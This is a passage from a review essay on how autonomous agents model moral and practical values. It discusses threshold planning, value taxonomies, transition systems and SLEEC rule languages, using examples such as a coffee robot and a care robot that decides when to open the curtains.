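The importance of a value therefore sets the minimum satisfaction of that value that the agent will accept. This is a substantial assumption, because in this model the agent always requires more satisfaction of a more important value. Someone might care about health more than anything else and still accept a fairly unhealthy meal.

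Some propositions have nothing to do with some values. "The guest is at the door", for example, has no taste. The model gives such a proposition the weight "?", for "indeterminate", which is not on the scale. Any comparison with "?" is false, so a proposition with this weight never counts as below the threshold and always passes. This is convenient, but it also lets through propositions that the designer forgot to assess. If "the guests know the diagnosis" is left at "?" for privacy, it passes the privacy test however high the threshold is.

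In their worked example, an agent has two values, Q and P, with thresholds of 1 and 2. (They suggest privacy and law enforcement as possible values.)

| Proposition | Weight on Q (threshold 1) | Weight on P (threshold 2) | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *p*₁ | 2 | 1 | fails on P |
| *p*₂ | 2 | 2 | passes |
| *p*₃ | 3 | 2 | passes |
| *p*₄ | 1 | 3 | passes |

P is the more demanding value here. (The sentence accompanying the example calls Q the demanding one, but the weights and the published program both show that it is P.) Although *p*₁ scores twice what Q requires, this does not make up for falling short on P.

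Wyner and colleagues explain the idea with coffee. An agent that cares little about taste has a low threshold for it and will drink a coffee whether it scores low or high. An agent with a high threshold will drink only the high-scoring coffee. The calculation would be the same if the value were privacy. Their paper presents the model as a framework for a form of consequentialist ethics, which judges actions by their results, but the value in this example is purely practical.

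### Planning with the thresholds

The thresholds sort propositions, but an agent has to choose actions, so Wyner and colleagues add the test to the STRIPS planning format. Their agent can use an action only if everything the action makes true is acceptable. The goal must also consist of acceptable propositions.

Suppose that *p*₂, *p*₃ and *p*₄ are acceptable and *p*₁ is not, as in the table above. The agent starts in a state where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are true and wants *p*₄ to be true. It has four actions to consider:

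| Action | Requires | Makes true | Makes false | Usable? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| O1 | *p*₁, *p*₂ | *p*₃ | *p*₁ | yes |
| O2 | *p*₂ | *p*₃ | nothing | yes |
| O3 | *p*₃ | *p*₄ | nothing | yes |
| O3′ | *p*₃ | *p*₁, *p*₄ | nothing | no |

An ordinary planner could finish with either O3 or O3′, since both reach the goal. The value-based planner rules out O3′ because that action makes *p*₁ true.

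This leaves two plans. O1 followed by O3 removes *p*₁, so the agent ends up with only acceptable propositions. O2 followed by O3 also reaches the goal but leaves *p*₁ in place. The planner allows both because its rules don't make the agent responsible for a bad state of affairs that already existed. Wyner and colleagues also define a stricter rule, under which an action that starts from an unacceptable proposition must remove it. They call ignoring such propositions the "liberal" option and removing all of them the "totalitarian" one.

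The basic test ignores what an action makes false, so the planner may miss a harm that consists of taking something away, depending on how the designer described the action. Suppose the guest is warm, and the robot opens a window to cool the coffee. If the designer describes this action only as making "the guest is warm" false, it adds nothing unacceptable and the planner permits it. The planner blocks it only if the designer includes "the guest is cold" among the things the action makes true.

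### What happens when practical values are added

Suppose a designer has a list of moral values *V* and adds a practical value *u*, such as taste. A proposition now has to pass all the old tests and one new one:

*A*(*V* ∪ {*u*}) = *A*(*V*) ∩ {*p* : it is not the case that *w*(*u*, *p*) < *T*(*u*)}

The new acceptable set is the part of the old set that also passes on taste, so it can never be larger than the old set. The same holds for the actions the planner can use, and so for its plans. Wyner and colleagues do not draw this conclusion, but it follows from their definition.

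Adding values can only take options away from the robot, even if the designer adds them to make it more considerate of its user's preferences. If each value ruled out a tenth of all propositions, independently of the others, ten values would leave about 35% of them and twenty would leave about 12%. Real values would probably rule out fewer, since "?" lets many propositions through and several values may rule out the same ones.

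Losing options is reasonable when the new value is privacy, but much less so when it is taste, as the earlier instant coffee case suggests. If "the guest has instant coffee" scores 1 on taste and the threshold is 2, the robot will not serve it, even if the guest feels faint and needs a hot drink and the coffee has the highest possible weight on benevolence. Poor taste blocks the action just as cruelty would, however narrowly the score misses the threshold.

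Lowering the threshold for taste to the bottom of the scale would stop it from blocking anything, but taste would then have no effect, because the model uses it only as a threshold. Given one jar of good coffee and one of bad, the robot would have no reason to choose the good one. People mostly use practical values to rank acceptable options, and this model has no step that does so. Wyner and colleagues acknowledge that the test is strict and mention more lenient versions in other work. They also leave the choice between two permitted actions for later research. A designer who added this step would need some priority or weighting among taste, cost and speed.

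The problem gets worse when agents work together. Wyner and colleagues suggest that two agents can cooperate if both accept the propositions in the states their plans pass through. Under that rule, an agent with high standards for coffee could block a joint plan that both agents consider morally acceptable.

The moral terminology is also a problem. Wyner and colleagues write that O3′ has "immoral" results, in quotation marks, and their program uses names such as "ethical" for whatever passes. But *p*₁ failed on a single value, P, which could be taste. The label doesn't affect what the agent does, but it would matter in an explanation, where it would be odd for the robot to tell its user that instant coffee is immoral. The program could avoid this because an intermediate step identifies which value a proposition fails on. The robot could then report "this falls short on taste" and let the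 user judge how serious that is, even though the planner treats all failures alike.

### Turning abstract values into checkable properties

Wyner and colleagues take the weight of each proposition as given, so a designer still has to find those weights. Zurek and Mokkas (2021), in *Value-Based Reasoning in Autonomous Agents*, developed an earlier model that converts a device's parameters into numerical levels for each value. This suits a value like speed, which an agent can measure, but it is harder to see which parameters would measure fairness.

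In *A Computational Framework for Human Values*, Osman and d'Inverno (2024) propose a *value taxonomy*, a diagram that starts with an abstract value and branches into more specific versions of it. The lowest points are properties that a program can check. Each point has an importance, which in their examples runs from −1 for a value someone opposes to 1 for a value they fully support. The importance of a general value is an average of the importances directly below it.

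Their main example is uHelp, an app for finding everyday help within a social network, such as someone to lend chairs for a party. A community of single mothers understood fairness as balanced give and take, because they wanted to keep out people who ask for help and never offer any. A community supporting older people found this unsuitable, since older people often need help without being able to volunteer. This community understood fairness as dividing the work evenly among the volunteers. A program can check this by measuring how far the actual distribution of tasks is from an even one and requiring the difference to stay below a set limit.

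Even a specific idea can have several checkable versions. The app could compare how often someone asks for help with how often they offer it, or with how often others choose them to help. Counting offers avoids a problem with the second version, in which a person who volunteers but is never chosen could not ask for anything.

To measure how well a community's behaviour fits its values, Osman and d'Inverno multiply the importance *I* of each property by its degree of satisfaction *s*, and then divide the total by the number of properties *n*:

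alignment = (*I*₁*s*₁ + … + *I*ₙ*s*ₙ) / *n*

In their example, balanced give and take has an importance of 1 and a satisfaction of 0.5, while even division of work has an importance of 0.5 and a satisfaction of 0.9. The alignment is (0.5 + 0.45) / 2 = 0.475.

Like the threshold model, this one does not distinguish between kinds of value. In their longer paper, *Modelling Human Values for AI Reasoning* (2024), Osman and d'Inverno deliberately avoid committing to any one psychological theory or list of values. They argue that designers should ask the people involved what they value, because new values emerge with new technologies and values differ between places. Firefighters in Costa Rica, for example, had very different values from firefighters in Catalonia. A community could even add the taste of the coffee at its meetings as a value in the model.

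Adding taste has a different effect here, because the new value can raise the overall score as well as lower it. Suppose the community gives taste an importance of 1 and a satisfaction of 0.4. Its alignment is then (0.5 + 0.45 + 0.4) / 3 = 0.45. If satisfaction fell to 0 for give and take but rose to 1 for taste, alignment would rise to about 0.48. So the threshold model penalises bad coffee too heavily, whereas averaging lets good coffee make up for too much unfairness. Giving taste a lower importance would fix this case, but some improvement in taste could still offset some loss of fairness.

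### Values as labels on changes

Both of these models assess how things are. Another group of models assesses how things change. A *transition system* is a map of possible states, with arrows for the actions that lead from one state to another. In the version that Atkinson and Bench-Capon use, each arrow represents what all the agents do at the same time, since the result of one agent's action may depend on the others. A function δ then labels every arrow for every value:

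δ(*q*, *q*′, *v*) = +, − or =

Going from state *q* to state *q*′ promotes the value *v*, demotes it or leaves it unchanged. An argument for an action has a standard form: in these circumstances, the agent should do this, because it will lead to a state that achieves some goal and promotes some value. Someone can object that the action also demotes another value. The objection defeats the argument unless the person judging the argument prefers the promoted value to the demoted one.

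Any sort of value can label an arrow, and the method works the same way whichever sort it is. Atkinson and Bench-Capon apply the system to the puzzle of a farmer who has to cross a river with a dog, a chicken and a bag of seeds. His boat can carry only one of them at a time, and if he leaves the wrong two together, one will eat the other. He ranks two practical values, his possessions and then making progress, above the company of his dog, which is at least partly a moral value. He gets everything across by choosing the best move at each step, without planning ahead. At one point he could take either the seeds or the dog, and he takes the dog because he values its company.

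Related models mix values in the same way. The agent in *Value-based Practical Reasoning* (2022) has a single ranking that covers privacy, safety and keeping itself in good condition, the last of which would be demoted by stepping into water. *Social Practices* (2022) defines each value as an ordering of states, and an action promotes the value if it leads to a better state in that ordering. For example, taking children to school by bike promotes sustainability, while taking them by car demotes it but may promote safety. These orderings alone do not determine whether safety or sustainability should take priority.

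In a more serious example, about road deaths, Atkinson and Bench-Capon consider a government that can install speed cameras, educate motorists or do nothing. They assume that either measure would save lives, but cameras intrude on privacy and education costs money. They treat the budget as a hard constraint, which in their system means ranking budget above life. They then rank life above freedom, and the government installs cameras. If there were enough money to rank life above budget, they would lean towards education, because it saves lives without intruding on privacy.

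Here, ranking a practical value above human life means only that the money is not available. A government that had the money but cared more about it than about lives would have the same ranking, so a reader of the model could not tell the two governments apart.

Wyner and colleagues also object that an agent in a transition system acts to promote its values but has no way to tell when a value has reached a satisfactory level. Drinking one beer can promote happiness, but drinking eight does not, because it leads to a hangover. Their model can represent this by giving "the agent has drunk one beer" a higher weight on happiness than "the agent has drunk eight beers".

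The objection is only partly right. Each label belongs to a pair of states, so a designer can mark the step from no beers to one as + and the step from seven to eight as −, provided the states record the number of beers. The labels don't record the level of happiness reached, so the designer has to work out the right label for each step by hand.

Atkinson and Bench-Capon's *States, Goals and Values* also offers a partial answer. It distinguishes *maximisers*, who always want more of something, from *satisficers*, who stop caring once they have enough. For a satisficer, an action promotes a value only if the value is below a threshold beforehand. In one of the paper's examples, an employee already has as much money as she wants, so working overtime does not promote money for her and higher pay will not persuade her to do it. A satisficer for whom one beer is enough would have no reason to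 order a second. The hangover needs a further rule because it makes things worse, rather than merely failing to improve them. Wyner and colleagues regard this approach as very complex, although the satisficing rule adds just one condition.

Transition systems also handle some practical values better than threshold models do. As Atkinson and Bench-Capon note, ending up with 100 in the bank promotes wealth only for someone who had less before. A threshold model gives "the agent has 100" the same weight whether the agent has just gained 50 or lost 500.

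### The robot that chooses dinner

Cranefield and colleagues built an agent that takes both levels and changes into account, a simplified care robot that orders and serves a meal to an elderly user. The options are toast, a frozen meal, pizza from a local company, and pizza from a multinational that is cheaper but less sustainable. The designers annotate each step of each plan with its effect on four values: the user's desire, health, wealth and sustainability. The first three mainly concern the user's own ends, and only sustainability is plainly about others.

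Each value *v* has a target, *T*(*v*), and a current level, *S*(*v*), which falls over time if nothing promotes the value. The robot chooses the plan that makes this total as small as possible:

Σ salience(*v*) × (max{*T*(*v*) − *S*(*v*), 0})²

Here *S*(*v*) is the level after the plan, and salience is how relevant the value is to the goal. Squaring the shortfall makes a value far below its target much more urgent than one slightly below. A value that has reached its target contributes nothing, so this agent would also have no reason to drink a second beer once its happiness had reached its target.

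In one example, the four values are equally salient and each has a target of 100. Their current levels are 110 for desire, 50 for health, 80 for wealth and 20 for sustainability. The last column below applies the formula to the effects that Cranefield and colleagues give. The effects of the local pizza are averages, because the robot walks to the shop in good weather and drives otherwise.

| Meal | Desire | Health | Wealth | Sustainability | Total (lower is better) |
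| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Local pizza | +20 | −3 | −20 | +8.5 | 9,521 |
| Multinational's pizza | +20 | −5 | −10 | −5 | 11,150 |
| Frozen meal | +10 | +10 | −7 | +15 | 6,554 |
| Toast | +5 | −10 | −1 | +20 | 7,641 |

Cranefield and colleagues report that the robot chooses the local pizza in this situation, but by their own figures the frozen meal is clearly better. The user's desire is already above its target, so the pizza's main advantage adds no value. The discrepancy may be a misprint and does not undermine the method, but the example should not count as evidence that the method gives sensible results.

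Two of their other results do fit the figures. If all four values are currently equally important, the robot chooses the frozen meal, and if wealth overrides everything else, it chooses toast. Cranefield and colleagues describe toast as highly unhealthy, but the robot has no minimum level of health that it must meet, so a strong enough concern for money can always outweigh the user's health. Wyner and colleagues' thresholds would prevent this, but they would also rule out meals that fall short on any other value.

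The example produced a problem with 194 variables and 370 constraints, which a standard solver solved in about a quarter of a second on a laptop. Choosing the numbers is harder, since someone has to decide that eating a pizza lowers health by five units and that defrosting a meal does not lower wealth by ten.

### Explaining a choice of coffee

Winikoff and colleagues use simpler, purely practical annotations for the quality, cost and distance of the coffee available to Jo, a visiting academic. Quality matters most to him, followed by saving money and then by using the nearest source. The kitchen machine requires a staff card, the shop requires money, and the third option requires his colleague Ann to be in her office.

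The program explains a choice by reporting the condition that made the chosen option possible, the conditions that ruled out other options, and Jo's preference for his choice over the options that were still available. If Ann is out and Jo goes to the shop, the explanation is that he had money, that Ann was not there, and that he prefers the shop's coffee to the kitchen's. This preference is the valuing in the explanation. The same procedure would work if the annotations included how well each option treats other people, but the study did not try this.

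The 109 people who ranked these explanations came from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Winikoff and colleagues divided them at random into three groups, and each group learned of a different choice of coffee. The five explanations were:

- a valuing along with beliefs, such as "This is the best possible coffee available; I had no money"
- an abstract valuing alone: "This is the best possible coffee available"
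- a specific valuing alone, such as that the coffee is better than the kitchen's and cheaper than the shop's
- beliefs alone, such as that Ann was in her room
- the goal and the beliefs that made the choice possible, such as "I wanted coffee; Ann was in her room"

The combined explanation and the specific valuing did better than the other three, and the difference was statistically significant. Two of the three groups also preferred the combined explanation to the specific valuing, so valuings alone were not always enough. The abstract valuing came last except in the group whose agent went to the shop, where "the best possible coffee" was a good explanation. People seem to want to know which features made the difference, not just that the option was best.

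Winikoff and Sidorenko (2023), in *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour*, tried a different situation. Participants imagined that SAM, an assistant on their phone, had bought them a bus ticket home without asking, although they usually walk or cycle. They then read five explanations, made from up to four elements:

- *beliefs*, such as that no bicycle was available
- *valuings*, such as that the bus is fastest and that speed is probably what matters most to the user
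- *desires*, such as wanting to let the user catch the bus
- *links*, which connect one step to a later one, such as needing a ticket in order to take the bus

Participants rated each of the five explanations from 1 to 7 for how believable, acceptable and comprehensible it was, and also ranked the five. Winikoff and Sidorenko recruited the participants through lectures at a New Zealand business school, emails to students at other institutions, and social media.

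The explanation with valuings and beliefs came first. The one with all four elements and the one with only valuings came next, and did not differ significantly from each other. The two without valuings came last. Including a valuing raised the odds that participants would prefer an explanation to about eleven times what they were without it (an increase of 1,002%). Beliefs increased the odds by 127% and desires by 72%, while links reduced them by 69%. The result for links is hard to interpret because only one explanation contained any, and it was also the longest.

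Winikoff and Sidorenko also asked participants how much they trusted SAM and how much they trusted technology in general. Among 74 respondents, the two were moderately correlated (0.46). The researchers find this encouraging because if general attitudes determined trust in a particular system, better explanations could do little to change it.

The two studies used different scenarios and agree on the main point, which makes the result more credible. They give designers a good reason to include practical values in an agent's model, because people want to hear about cost, speed and quality when an agent explains itself. But neither study included a moral value. People who are satisfied to learn that an agent chose the bus because speed matters most to them might react differently if an agent disclosed their diagnosis and explained, in the same way, that it had preferred speed to privacy.

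## One rule language for social, legal, ethical and cultural norms

A designer can write rules for what the agent should do in particular situations instead of giving each value a weight. Townsend, Paterson and colleagues (2022) proposed a way to do this for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural (SLEEC) norms in *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules*. Every rule has the form "when this happens, do that, unless...". Researchers in Britain, Canada and Italy have since developed formal languages, checking tools and control software for such rules.

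The household robot could use this form for both etiquette and confidentiality. An etiquette rule might be "when a guest arrives, bow, unless the guest holds out a hand, in which case shake it". A confidentiality rule might be "when a guest asks about the user's health, decline to answer, unless the user has agreed to share it, in which case answer".

### Reasons for a single form

Under international guidelines, AI systems should respect dignity, privacy and human oversight. Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026) point out in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* that an engineer cannot tell from such principles what a particular robot should do. A rule with a trigger and a response specifies this behaviour, and software can check whether the robot's design follows the rule.

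Townsend and colleagues include customs alongside moral and legal norms because a single action often involves several of them. They deliberately draw no sharp boundaries between the categories, since their aim is to cover everything people might expect of a robot. Dignity in adult care, for example, can call for all of these actions:

| Label | Example action |
| --- | --- |
| Social | address the user by a preferred title, such as Dr or Rabbi |
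| Legal | keep sensitive information confidential unless the user permits disclosure |
| Ethical | let the user do things they prefer to do themselves, such as making tea |
| Empathetic | leave doors open so that the user can move around easily |
| Cultural | help the user put on religious vestments |

"Empathetic" differs from the other terms. Townsend and colleagues regard empathy as a human capacity for noticing whether things are going well or badly for someone. They expect the designers to use it but do not expect the robot to have it.

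The form also has to be readable for non-programmers. Townsend, Parnell and colleagues (2025), in *Normative conflict resolution through human–autonomous agent interaction*, note that "when A then B unless C" could be written "if A and not C, then B". They kept "unless" on the advice of lawyers, ethicists, sociologists and psychologists, and because it makes rules with several exceptions easier to read.

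### From a principle to a rule

The 2022 paper works through the example of a robot that helps people get dressed at home. The process starts with general principles. Townsend and colleagues model these on the philosopher W. D. Ross's list of basic duties (fidelity, reparation, gratitude, non-maleficence, benevolence, self-improvement and justice), and add principles from law, professional codes, religious doctrine and custom. They do not rank these principles, so a custom starts out equal to a moral principle.

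However, the principles they pick for the dressing robot (beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy and privacy) are all moral. A custom such as using someone's title fits easily because it shows respect. It is harder to find a principle behind a custom about which side of the plate the fork goes on.

Next, the stakeholders, who include users, carers, lawyers and engineers, choose a *proxy* for each principle, something concrete that can stand in for it and that matches what the robot can do. For example, the user's assent is a proxy for autonomy, and the robot can detect it through voice recognition. Customs go through the same step but need it less, since "bow to guests" already names an action, unlike "respect autonomy".

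The stakeholders can then write a simple rule that the robot should open the curtains when the user tells it to. This respects the user's autonomy, but people outside might see the user undressed. The stakeholders judge that privacy matters more here and add a *defeater*, an "unless" clause that cancels or replaces what the rule requires. If the user is undressed, the robot keeps the curtains closed and explains why. The stakeholders then check the new rule for further problems. A refusal could upset the user badly, so they add another defeater that has the robot open the curtains if the user is highly distressed. They stop once it seems clear that further exceptions would add nothing relevant.

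Rules about customs develop in the same way. Under one example rule, the robot chooses clothing according to the user's cultural dress preference and gender, unless the user advises otherwise. The user's instruction alone is enough to override the custom here, but it is not enough to override privacy in the curtain rule. This difference comes only from what the stakeholders wrote after "unless".

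This process mostly leaves out practical values. Townsend and colleagues contrast moral, cultural and social choices with "technical and operational" ones, and the SLEEC rules add to a separate specification of the robot's tasks.

### Whether the labels have any effect

Townsend and colleagues attach the labels only after they have written a rule, and a rule can have several. They also record whether the rule's impact on each principle is positive or negative, and how severe it is. Seeing a severe impact may lead the people writing the rules to add an exception. The robot does not use the labels.

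In *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026) wrote nine rules for a robot that helps patients with diabetes to exercise and keep to a diet. They labelled each rule with a kind of norm, such as "legal" or "cultural", but their grammar for rules has no place for these labels. It covers only a rule's name, the context in which it applies, its conditions, its obligations and any time limits. Swapping "legal" and "cultural" throughout the list would therefore not change the robot's behaviour.

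Under one of these rules, when a patient who cares about privacy is ready to train, the robot has a single obligation to greet the patient in their own language, close the door and start the session. De Sanctis and colleagues class any failure to carry out an obligation as "ethics-disregarding", so a robot that skipped the greeting would be in the same category as one that failed to alert a nurse.

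The annotations can still prompt useful discussion. One rule stops the robot from sharing a patient's data without consent. Experts who reviewed it disagreed about whether it protects the patient's autonomy or merely reflects a legal requirement. De Sanctis and colleagues changed the annotation as a result, but the robot withholds the data either way. The labels and annotations are a checklist for people writing and reviewing rules, and don't affect what the rules mean.

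### The logic of "unless"

Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, translated the rules into propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if". They first had to decide what "unless" means. It is tempting to read "Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome" as implying that she does not attend if she is in Rome. But a speaker can add "though if she is in Rome she may attend remotely" without contradiction. The sentence only suggests that she would be absent, and the suggestion is not part of its meaning. They therefore follow the philosopher W. V. O. Quine and read "φ unless ψ" as "if not ψ, then φ":

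φ UNLESS ψ = ¬ψ → φ

The phrase "in which case" supplies what should happen when the exception does hold:

φ UNLESS ψ IN WHICH CASE χ = (¬ψ → φ) ∧ (ψ → χ)

For the curtain rule, let *a* mean that the user asks the robot to open the curtains, *d* that the user is dressed, and *h* that the user is highly distressed. Three more letters stand for obligations: *o* to open the curtains, *n* not to open them, and *s* to explain the refusal. The whole rule becomes:

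(*a* ∧ *d* → *o*) ∧ (*a* ∧ ¬*d* ∧ ¬*h* → *n* ∧ *s*) ∧ (*a* ∧ ¬*d* ∧ *h* → *o*)

If the user asks for the curtains to be opened, the agent opens them if the user is dressed or highly distressed, and otherwise gives an explanation.

A greeting rule with two exceptions would have the same structure with different letters. SLEEC rules therefore share a vocabulary and rules of inference, whether they concern privacy or bowing. The formula contains no weights, so the rules have no common scale.

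The obligations here are ordinary propositions, with no deontic operators. This keeps the logic simple, but it leaves *o* and *n* logically unrelated. If one rule required the robot to open the curtains (*o*) and another required it not to (*n*), the formulas would be consistent, and the robot would have both obligations. A designer has to add ¬(*o* ∧ *n*) to make the two obligations inconsistent. De Sanctis and colleagues add a similar constraint for opening and closing a door.

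The order of the exceptions also matters. In Troquard and colleagues' translation, a later "unless" applies only if all the earlier ones are true. De Sanctis and colleagues adopt this reading in their rule for a patient who has stopped exercising. The robot shows the next exercise after a minute, unless the patient did too few repetitions, in which case it offers encouragement, unless it has already done so, in which case it asks the patient for input, unless the exercises have caused physical problems, in which case it suspends the session and alerts a nurse. A patient who finished every repetition but is now in pain will therefore see the next exercise. De Sanctis and colleagues say they meant the physical check to come after encouragement, and that the robot's ordinary program should deal with severe problems. Calinescu and colleagues, by contrast, appear to let the last true exception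 decide the response, so the robot would suspend the session and alert a nurse. A lawyer who writes a rule in plain English needs to know which reading the engineers will use.

Troquard and colleagues proved that deciding whether a set of SLEEC rules implies a given obligation is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. The problem is this hard because SLEEC rules are as expressive as ordinary propositional logic. For example, "*p* or *q* or *r*" can be written as "if not *p*, then *r*, unless *q*", with nothing required if *q* is true. The problem can be solved in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size) if every condition is a negated proposition and every obligation is an unnegated one.

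This is less of an obstacle for a working robot than it may seem. If the robot's sensors have determined whether each condition holds, and each obligation is just a list of actions, the robot only has to find which part of each rule applies. Translating the rules into logic is not a problem either, because the length of a translated rule grows at most with the square of the original's length.

Troquard and colleagues also apply the form to queueing. An office calls people in order of arrival, unless someone has agreed to let people with a certain disability go first, and a person with that disability is waiting and wants priority. In their example, Ana has number 3 and Luc, who is blind, has number 5. The program calls Luc and thanks Ana. The default is a convention and the exception depends on two people's preferences, but the rule has the same structure as the one about curtains.

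### Vague conditions

The curtain formula treats "dressed" and "highly distressed" as either true or false. Assadi and Inverardi (2026), in *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, instead use fuzzy logic, which allows a statement to be true to a degree between 0 and 1. They also replace "unless" with a chain of "if", "else if" and "else", though this doesn't change when the curtains should be opened.

Each garment gets a score for how far it makes the user count as dressed. A dress scores 1, sleepwear 0.8, trousers or a skirt 0.5, a top 0.4 and jewellery 0. The robot adds up the scores, counting each type of garment only once, so extra pairs of socks add nothing. It then compares the total with a threshold set by the user, such as 0.8. A shirt and trousers reach 0.9, so the user counts as dressed. In another example, a sock and a hat score 0.12 and 0.11, so the user does not.

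Distress depends on age, blood pressure, heart rate and body temperature. The robot works out how well each measurement fits a category, such as "medium" or "high" for heart rate. Each combination of categories has a rule that assigns a distress level *D*ᵢ of 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8. A rule's weight *w*ᵢ is the degree to which its worst-fitting measurement fits, and the final score is a weighted average:

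*D*\* = Σ *D*ᵢ*w*ᵢ / Σ *w*ᵢ

In the example, the score of 0.635 is above the cut-off of 0.6, so the robot opens the curtains even though the user is undressed.

The method makes vague words usable, but the final decision is still yes or no. A distress score of 0.59 would keep the curtains closed and 0.61 would open them, however little the user was wearing. The method does not put clothing and distress on a common scale, so slightly more distress cannot make up for slightly less clothing. The measurements behind the distress score are also questionable, since a fever or a brisk walk might raise them without any emotional distress. Assadi and Inverardi illustrate the method with this one case and do not test it on people.

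Their treatment of clothing shows how a custom can enter a moral rule. The curtain rule protects privacy, but they acknowledge that what counts as "dressed" depends partly on culture. A designer could use the same rule in two countries and still need to score the same garment differently in each.

### A fire alarm and a refused call for help

Calinescu and colleagues show how rules can conflict in the case of a robot that supports someone with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home. Three of its rules are:

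- **R1:** At mealtimes, tell the user within 10 minutes, unless the user is occupied, in which case remind them later.
- **R2:** When the smoke alarm sounds, call emergency support within 2 minutes.
- **R3:** When someone is on the floor, call emergency support within 4 minutes, unless they do not assent, in which case do not call for 4 minutes.

Suppose the user falls and refuses help, and then the smoke alarm sounds. R2 requires a call that R3 may forbid. Calinescu and colleagues refer to a three-minute ban on calling and write that the rules conflict if the alarm sounds within three minutes of the fall. But their table of rules gives a four-minute ban, so the figures need recalculating.

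With a four-minute ban, the robot can obey both rules if it still has time to make the fire call after the ban ends. An alarm three minutes after the fall gives it until minute five, so it can call between minutes four and five. The rules clash only if the alarm sounds within about two minutes of the fall. (With a three-minute ban, this would be one minute.)

| Alarm sounds | R2 requires a call | With a four-minute ban | With a one-minute ban |
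| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| at the time of the fall | in minutes 0–2 | impossible | possible in minutes 1–2 |
| 1 minute later | in minutes 1–3 | impossible | possible in minutes 1–3 |
| 3 minutes later | in minutes 3–5 | possible in minutes 4–5 | possible in minutes 3–5 |

The last column shows the solution Calinescu and colleagues suggest, cutting the ban to one minute. This removes the conflict, as would any ban shorter than two minutes. But the shorter ban applies even when there is no fire, so the robot may call an ambulance after only one minute for a user who falls, is fully conscious and does not want one. And if the fall and the fire happen together, the robot still has to wait a minute before reporting the fire, because the user refused help with the fall. An exception to the ban for fires would avoid both problems.

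When they describe the robot's control software, Calinescu and colleagues say a "higher-priority trigger" such as the smoke alarm can override the ban. This outcome is sensible, but the written rules include no priorities.

### Checking a whole set of rules

Software can look for four sorts of problem in a set of rules:

- *Conflict*: the robot cannot always obey both of two rules, as with the fire and the fall.
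- *Redundancy*: obeying one rule always means obeying another. A rule to call within five minutes of a smoke alarm would add nothing to R2.
- *Insufficiency*: the rules fail to prevent something that the stakeholders want to avoid, which they enter as a "concern".
- *Over-restrictiveness*: the rules prevent something that the robot has to be able to do, which they enter as a "fact".

The SLEEC-TK toolkit checks pairs of rules for conflicts and redundancies. It translates them into a process algebra, a mathematical language for sequences of events, in which a "tock" marks each unit of time. Another tool, LEGOS-SLEEC, translates the whole set of rules into first-order logic and can check for all four problems. Neither tool requires rules to be labelled as moral or conventional.

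R3 turned out to be too restrictive. An unconscious person cannot assent, so the rule forbids the robot to call for help when a fallen person may need it most. The revised rule forbids the call only if the user refuses and is responsive. The robot therefore needs a new ability, such as asking "Are you okay?" and detecting whether the user answers.

This check also brings practical purposes into the formal model. The designer of the coffee robot could enter "a guest can get coffee" as a fact, and the software would report a problem if the privacy and etiquette rules together made this impossible. The practical purpose thus gives the designer a reason to relax a rule that forbids too much, whereas adding a practical value in Wyner and colleagues' threshold model could only rule out more options.

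However, a fact only has to be achievable. A set of rules passes if the guest can get coffee somehow, even if the coffee is slow to arrive, expensive and awful. The designer could make the fact stricter, for example by requiring coffee within five minutes, but a stricter fact, like a threshold, would not help the robot choose between two acceptable coffees.

Another check compares the robot's design with its rules. In one example, the engineers let the robot finish fetching ingredients before it responds to a fall. The tool found a sequence of events in which five minutes pass before the call, one more than R3 allows, so the engineers have to change the design. The rule takes priority over efficiency, as a rule about greetings would. If the stakeholders cannot find rules and abilities that work together, or the robot is no longer useful once they remove the problematic abilities, Calinescu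 and colleagues recommend cancelling the robot.

### Running the rules on a robot

De Sanctis and colleagues built a program that applies the rules while a robot is working. It monitors the robot's sensors, works out which obligations apply and passes them to the robot's control system, which carries them out before anything it had already planned. The rules therefore limit behaviour that the robot otherwise chooses for other reasons.

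In tests on 750 cases with randomly chosen conditions, the program produced the expected obligation every time. The average delay was 76.1 milliseconds and the longest was 104 milliseconds. Evaluating the rules took 1.68 milliseconds on average, so most of the delay came from the surrounding software and communication.

They also generated 110 artificial rule sets, each with 10 to 60 rules and up to 20 clauses per rule, and ran 50 cases on each. Evaluation time grew roughly with the square of the total number of clauses. This should rarely matter in practice, because a set about the size of the largest they found in earlier work, which has 39 rules, took about 15 milliseconds to evaluate.

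These experiments show that the program applies its rules correctly and quickly. They provide much less evidence that the robot behaves ethically, because the expected answers came from the same rules. The test software also supplied the conditions directly, so the robot did not have to recognise that a patient was tired or in pain. De Sanctis and colleagues demonstrated one rule on a real humanoid robot, in a prototype that did not yet implement time limits. The four experts who reviewed the rules had all published research on SLEEC methods, and none was a patient or a nurse.

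### The reasons behind the exceptions

The curtain rule requires the robot to open the curtains for an undressed user who is highly distressed. The stakeholders chose this because they consider the psychological harm of a refusal worse than the loss of privacy. Their notes record this reason, with plus signs for autonomy and psychological health and a minus sign for privacy, but the robot has only the rule.

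This becomes a problem when something unexpected happens, such as builders appearing on scaffolding outside the window. Opening the curtains would then mean a much greater loss of privacy, but the robot opens them anyway. The stakeholders could add an exception for builders, but they would need another for the bathroom door and another for video calls, because a decision about privacy in one rule does not apply to the others. Some designs avoid this by ranking duties above desires in the agent itself.

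The robot's explanations are also incomplete. It can tell the user that it kept the curtains closed because the user was undressed, but not why privacy outweighed the request. In Winikoff and Sidorenko's bus ticket study, people strongly preferred explanations that mentioned what mattered to the agent or its user.

Defenders of SLEEC rules reply that they deliberately left out a general ranking. Townsend and colleagues argue that the importance of a principle depends on context, and that people can make reasonable judgements about it without a single scale. They also accept that no list of exceptions will be complete. The 2025 paper adds that even "prevent harm before respecting autonomy" fails as a general ranking, because the harm may be trivial and the interference with autonomy serious. Townsend and colleagues also reject adding up considerations for and against an action, since one consideration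 can change the importance of another.

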